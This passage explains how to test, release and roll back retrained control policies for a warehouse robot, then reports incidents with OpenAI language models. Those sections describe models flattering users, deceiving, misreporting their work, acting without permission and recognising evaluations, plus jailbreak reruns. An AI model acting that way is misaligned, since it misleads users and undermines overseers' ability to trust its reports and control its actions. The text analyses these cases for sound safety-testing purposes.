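This works only for small networks. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) compared the ACAS Xu aircraft networks with copies whose weights they had rounded. Each network has five inputs, 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights, and the largest image classifiers in their tests had a few thousand hidden units. The BipedalWalker agent in Kang and colleagues' study has 690,000 weights. Retraining also usually changes the weights more than rounding does, which widens the limits. For a robot with cameras, the engineer may be able to compare only a small part of the network, such as the last layers.

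### Keeping failures for later versions

Before adding a failure to the permanent set, the engineer reruns it from the saved start and key, and confirms that the oracle was right and that the robot could have avoided the failure. Ahuja and colleagues store a description, a severity, a date and a status with each reported fault. The status matters because tests go out of date. For example, if the warehouse puts a barrier in front of a doorway, a test that requires braking there may no longer be valid.

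Earlier fixes should also be retested after retraining. When users report a serious fault in Alexa, the team first adds a handwritten rule that takes the affected requests away from the policy. Whether the rule applies can depend on the policy's output, so after retraining it may no longer catch those requests. For each stored request, the team therefore estimates the probability that the new policy gets it wrong and the probability that the request reaches the policy at all. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the probability of both is at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The update fails the check if this lower bound is above a set limit.

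Ahuja and colleagues use this lowest possible value to avoid blocking updates unnecessarily. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, this value is 0.1, but the true value could be as high as 0.2. For faults that can injure people, using the higher figure is safer.

If the team then trains the robot on its failures, the robot has new weights and the team must start again from the first step, because retraining can cause new failures. Kang and colleagues took a BipedalWalker agent that failed 16 of 1,000 random tests and trained it further on crashes found by either MDPFuzz or random testing. After training on the MDPFuzz crashes, the agent failed 13 tests, nine of which were regressions, meaning tests it had passed before. After training on the crashes from random testing, it failed 26, including 20 regressions.

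A repair can also fit the policy too closely to one search method. After the agent was trained on crashes from a fuzzer called CureFuzz, CureFuzz found as many crashes as before, and random testing found 48% more. The failure rate on the 1,000 separate tests rose only from 1.6% to 1.7%, so that set was too small to show the damage clearly. The engineer should search the repaired policy with a method that did not supply its training data, and run it for as long as it ran on the previous version.

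The faults in the hidden set have to differ from those used in training. Amazon's set contained about 50 requests from 10 to 15 reported faults. Ahuja and colleagues used two-thirds of the requests for training and kept the rest for testing, with every fault represented in both parts. A policy that passes has therefore learned to handle those faults, but the result doesn't show how it would handle a new one.

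The warehouse team could instead divide its records by incident. With 15 past incidents, it might train on ten and hide all the records of the other five, but training would then do nothing to prevent those five from happening again. For an incident that injured someone, the team can train on the original and hide variations with a different walking speed or corner.

Once the team has adjusted the training until the robot passes a hidden test, that test is no longer hidden. The team should then move it to the permanent set and replace it with a new one, for example one based on an incident since the last release.

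## What result should allow a retrained policy to be released?

Suppose the warehouse team runs the old and retrained policies on the same 1,000 scenarios, giving both policies the same starting state and random key in each one. The old policy fails 20 scenarios and the retrained policy fails 15. The failure rate has dropped from 2.0% to 1.5%, but these rates don't show which scenarios had a different outcome.

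### Comparing the policies scenario by scenario

| | New policy succeeds | New policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old policy succeeds** | 971 | 9 |
| **Old policy fails** | 14 | 6 |

Retraining fixed 14 scenarios and broke 9. Both policies had the same result in the other 977, so those scenarios don't help show which policy is better. If the two were equally reliable, each of the 23 changed scenarios would be as likely to be a fix as a break. The exact McNemar test is based on this assumption.

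The chance of 9 or fewer heads in 23 tosses is 0.20. A two-sided test also counts equally uneven results in the other direction, which doubles the p-value to about 0.40. Two equally reliable policies would produce a split at least this uneven in about 40% of such comparisons, so the test does not show that either policy is better. A split of 17 fixes and 6 breaks would give a p-value of 0.035, below the usual threshold of 0.05, while 16 and 7 would give 0.09.

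A high p-value doesn't show that the policies are equally safe. The new policy failed 5 fewer scenarios per 1,000, with an approximate 95% interval from 14 fewer to 4 more. If the team had decided beforehand to tolerate at most 5 more failures per 1,000, this result would narrowly meet the limit.

Pairing is most useful when both policies fail many of the same scenarios. Suppose the old policy fails 200 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one fails 180, fixing 25 failures and introducing 5. The paired test gives a p-value of about 0.0003. A test that treats the two sets of results as independent gives about 0.25, because it doesn't account for the same 175 scenarios failing under both policies.

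The coin-toss calculation assumes the changed scenarios are independent. If all nine breaks involve the same blind corner, they may be one fault counted nine times, which would make the p-value unreliable.

### Reviewing each regression

The nine regressions need individual review whatever the p-value. With a greedy policy and fixed random keys, each one recurs on every rerun, so the new weights certainly fail in those scenarios. The significance test only estimates what would happen over many other scenarios.

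Counting failures also gives each one the same weight. Suppose that in the 14 fixed scenarios the old robot had waited too long in front of a coat and delivered its box late. In the nine newly broken scenarios, the new robot delivers late in eight and hits a person in the other. The count has improved by five even though the robot has become more dangerous.

Once a rerun has confirmed a regression, the reviewer assigns a severity and looks for causes that several regressions share. The reviewer also considers how often the situation arises in the warehouse. A team that wants to test forklifts thoroughly might put them in 100 of the 1,000 scenarios, although the robot encounters one in only 1 of 500 ordinary runs. The 1.5% failure rate on the test set would then not be a reliable estimate of how often the robot fails on a working day.

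Some regressions are acceptable. A robot that now brakes earlier for people may miss a delivery deadline it used to meet, and the owner may accept that. The reviewer should record the reason for allowing the regression, since whoever reviews the next retrained policy will probably face the same question.

### A rule fixed before testing

The team should write down what counts as a pass before it sees the results. Otherwise, it will be tempted to reclassify an inconvenient collision as unrealistic. The limits below are invented for the warehouse robot, and another owner would choose different ones.

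| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Named critical scenarios | No failure in 200 scenarios, each run with 29 random keys |
| Regressions, by severity | None that could injure a person, at most 2 that damage goods, at most 10 that only cause delay |
| Collision rate | 95% upper limit below 1 in 1,000 ordinary runs |
| Subgroups | The same collision limit on the day shift, on the night shift, near forklifts and at blind corners |

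The policy has to meet every condition to be released. The policy with nine regressions would not qualify because one of them injures a person, even though it has fewer failures in total than before.

The critical scenarios include past accidents and the hazards that the team considers most serious. The 29 runs will probably expose a failure that occurs one time in ten, but not one that occurs one time in a thousand. The collision limit covers ordinary operation. By the 3/n rule, the robot needs about 3,000 new runs without a collision to meet it. The limit is absolute rather than relative to the old policy because, if the old robot was too dangerous, a slightly safer one may be too dangerous as well.

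Subgroups need their own check because an improvement in a large group can hide a decline in a small one. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 scenarios involve forklifts, and failures there rise from one to six while failures elsewhere fall from 19 to nine. The total still falls from 20 to 15. Even if the policy passed all 50 forklift scenarios, that would only show that its failure rate near forklifts is below about 6%.

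Supporting a limit of 1 collision in 1,000 runs in each of ten subgroups would take 3,000 collision-free runs per subgroup, or 30,000 altogether. Requiring a pass in all ten doesn't make an unsafe robot more likely to be released, because it still has to pass in the subgroup where it is unsafe. But it does make a safe robot more likely to fail. A robot that collides once in 10,000 runs, a tenth of the limit, has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a collision, but only a 5% chance of doing so in all ten subgroups.

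The team can reduce this problem by planning longer tests that allow one collision. With about 4,700 runs per group and at most one collision in each group, the same robot passes all ten groups about 43% of the time. The upper limit on the collision rate stays the same. An engineer would still have to examine every collision. Any collision that breaks another condition of the rule would block the release.

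### Repeated attempts against one test set

If a team keeps adjusting the training and retesting until a version of the robot passes, each attempt is another chance to pass by luck, just as when a team picks the best of several candidates. Suppose every version collides once in 1,000 runs and has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is about 23% with five versions and 40% with ten, even if the team tests each version on new runs.

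A team can allow for this by deciding in advance how many attempts it will make and dividing the 5% among them. For ten attempts, each version may have at most a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly. The number of collision-free runs needed is then

ln(10 / 0.05) / 0.001 ≈ 5,300

instead of 3,000. This correction even allows the team to reuse the same hidden scenarios, as long as it stops at the first pass and learns nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. Each new version then depends only on the number of earlier failures, so there are at most ten versions that could reach the test, and the scenarios cannot influence what those versions are.

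The correction stops working once the team sees which scenarios failed, because the team can then train the robot to pass them. The team should test the repaired robot on those scenarios again, but it must estimate the collision rate from runs it had not seen when it retrained the robot.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a language model released in September 2026, describes both kinds of test. OpenAI reran jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) from earlier testing periods and searched for new ones with its latest automated attackers. Rerunning the old jailbreaks shows whether known weaknesses have been fixed, but only the new search can find others.

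### Why approval covers only the tested weights

The test results belong to one set of weights, and running the same training program again with a new random seed produces another.

Suppose the training recipe usually works, but one run in ten produces a robot that fails to brake at the blind corner. The team tests one good result and approves it. Another run of the recipe would still have a 10% chance of producing the faulty robot. To approve the recipe itself, the team would have to train and test many policies. If ten out of ten pass, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad runs is

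1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

so as many as a quarter of future runs could still be bad. Testing the next set of weights directly is usually cheaper.

If an engineer rounds the weights after the test to fit them on the robot's computer, or averages them with those of another approved version, the result is a new policy that may behave differently. To detect such changes, the team can record a cryptographic hash of the tested weights file (a short code calculated from its contents) and have each robot check it before loading the weights. The approval should also name the sensor filter and the version of the runtime guard, because the robot's behaviour depends on both.

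### Running the new policy without control

Before the new policy controls the robot, it can run in shadow mode, where it receives the live sensor readings and chooses an action at each step, but the robot follows the old policy. This puts nobody at additional risk as long as the extra computation doesn't slow the old policy down.

Shadow mode can reveal faults that a simulator misses, such as a reading in the wrong units or a network that takes too long to output an action. It also shows where the two policies disagree under the building's current conditions. At 200 runs a day, two weeks produce 2,800 runs, and if the policies disagree in 2% of them, engineers have 56 to examine. If both policies are deterministic, the runs in which they choose the same action at every step count as evidence for the new weights, as in a replay of old logs.

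Shadow mode cannot show where the new policy's own actions would lead. In the earlier braking example, it would record the first disagreement between the policies, 4 metres from the person, but not the collision that would follow under the new policy.

### Limited release, monitoring and rollback

A limited release gives the new policy control of one robot, perhaps in one part of the building with a supervisor nearby. It tests the real brakes and the reactions of real people in the states the new policy reaches. If the supervisor caps the speed at 1 metre per second, the results don't show how the robot will behave at 2 metres per second.

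Rare harm can still go unnoticed at this stage, but a limited release reduces the damage a faulty policy can do. Suppose the owner has 50 robots, each making 200 runs a day, and the new policy causes one collision in 1,000 runs. It would cause about ten collisions a day on all 50 robots, but only about one every five days on a single robot.

Monitoring can detect a problem sooner if it counts warning signs that are more common than injuries, such as interventions by the runtime guard. Suppose the guard used to intervene in 2 of every 1,000 runs, and it intervenes in 9 of the new policy's first 1,000. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, the chance of 9 or more would be about 1 in 4,000. The owner could then withdraw the policy before it hits anyone. But monitoring only finds what the team has chosen to record, and if the guard fails to detect a person, there will be no intervention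 to count.

The owner should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, which is a return to the old weights. *Ctrl-Z* (Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues, 2019) automated this decision during training. The program trained a simulated robot for 30 episodes, then ran it for 20 more and compared each of those 20 rewards with each reward from earlier saved versions. If the current policy earned more in fewer than 10% of the comparisons with some earlier version, the program restored the version that beat it by the widest margin. The method improved one learning algorithm on five of six tasks and did not harm a more stable one.

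The same rule would be a poor safety test for the warehouse robot. Suppose the old policy earns 100 in each of 20 runs, while the new one earns 102 in 19 runs and −500 in the run where the robot hits someone. If each new run is compared with each old run, the new policy wins 19 × 20 = 380 of the 400 comparisons, or 95%, so the program would keep it. Dasagi and colleagues chose a statistic that ignores the size of each reward because it resists outliers, but a safety test needs to detect outliers like this collision.

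Rollback also requires the team to have kept the old weights, together with the filter and guard they ran with, and to know that the old policy is still safe. If the warehouse has a new floor on which the old policy brakes too late, restoring the old weights would create a different danger, and stopping the robots is better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a language-model update shows that these checks can work as planned and still miss a fault. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April. The new version was more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

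OpenAI had combined several changes that looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately therefore could not replace testing the final weights.

OpenAI tested those too. The automated evaluations generally looked good, including the ones on behaviour. In a small A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions.

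The A/B test was a limited release that measured the wrong thing. Users can prefer an answer that agrees with them even when it harms them, and the training had already used similar ratings as a reward. The test was therefore likely to miss the fault those ratings had helped cause.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout was complete, monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's earlier statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a fault could reach more people in a weekend than one in almost any robot fleet could.

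OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also planned sycophancy tests and, for some updates, a trial phase for volunteers. In October 2026, when it updated two models already in use, it published separate results, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users and performance in cases that users had flagged.

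### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model follows human intentions. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

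According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had improved in other ways, including progress on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. A more persistent model may also be more likely to continue when it should stop and ask. A score that averaged persistence with staying within authorised limits could have risen while the model became less safe.

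Calling this a regression caused by retraining would require knowing what GPT-6.1 Astra was trained from. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI will keep the base for further reinforcement learning and later GPT-6 models, but none of these accounts establishes whether GPT-6.1 Astra's own training started from the weights of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have started from a different base, in which case the two versions have less in common than their names suggest.

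The comparison with the earlier version is still informative. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the new model did worse in two safety evaluations, without naming them. If OpenAI used the same test cases for both models and counted failures, the new model must have failed at least one case that the old one passed. The reports don't give the number of such cases, or of cases that only the new model passed.

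OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. Any failure by a later model on the same cases would therefore be a regression. The 0% should be reported with the number of cases tested, because a model with no failures in 100 cases could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

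OpenAI released two new models despite finding some regressions. It published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A commentary on the card, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the finding that the models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that they were less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted how readily they refuse high-risk requests. The commentary describes this problem as only partly mitigated.

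GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. A model that behaves differently during testing can meet every condition of a release rule and still cause harm in use. The warehouse robot could have a simpler version of the same problem if its policy learned to brake only for people who look the way the simulator draws them.

### What the law requires after retraining

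Legal duties depend on the product and the country. The EU's AI Act, the US rules for medical devices and the United Nations rules for vehicle software all require a new official assessment for some changes and let the developer make others alone, but their criteria differ.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

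Retraining isn't automatically a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43 exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. If the provider of a high-risk robot had documented plans for monthly retraining on new shelf layouts, with set tests and limits, a policy that stayed within those limits would not need a new assessment. Unplanned retraining that made the robot drive faster among people would probably require one if it affected compliance.

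The provider has to make that judgement first and decides how to test. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and monitoring after release, but it sets no maximum number of regressions. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

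In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without another submission.

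Under the FDA's guidance, a plan should describe the intended modifications, give a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the acceptance criteria and how updates reach users. After retraining, the manufacturer must follow the protocol and keep records. The plan doesn't cover retrained versions that miss the acceptance criteria or changes that it didn't describe.

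A change plan authorised by the FDA comes closest to a release rule fixed before testing. The manufacturer proposes the tests and limits, and the FDA reviews them before authorising the plan. The FDA does not normally review each later retrained version, so the weights can change many times under one authorisation, and the manufacturer has to catch any regression itself.

UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in the EU, Japan and other countries that have adopted it, requires vehicle manufacturers to have an audited system for managing software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects any system covered by the vehicle's type approval (the official approval of a vehicle design). It must also check for effects on other systems the vehicle needs to operate safely. If the update affects the approved characteristics, the manufacturer must contact the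 approval authority, which may require an extension or a new approval.

The regulation also requires that a vehicle be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway. This requirement does not cover a driving policy that installs correctly but brakes too late, and the regulation lets the manufacturer choose the tests for finding such a fault. The United States has not adopted the regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles and generally need no approval before an update, but they must recall vehicles if an update creates a safety defect.
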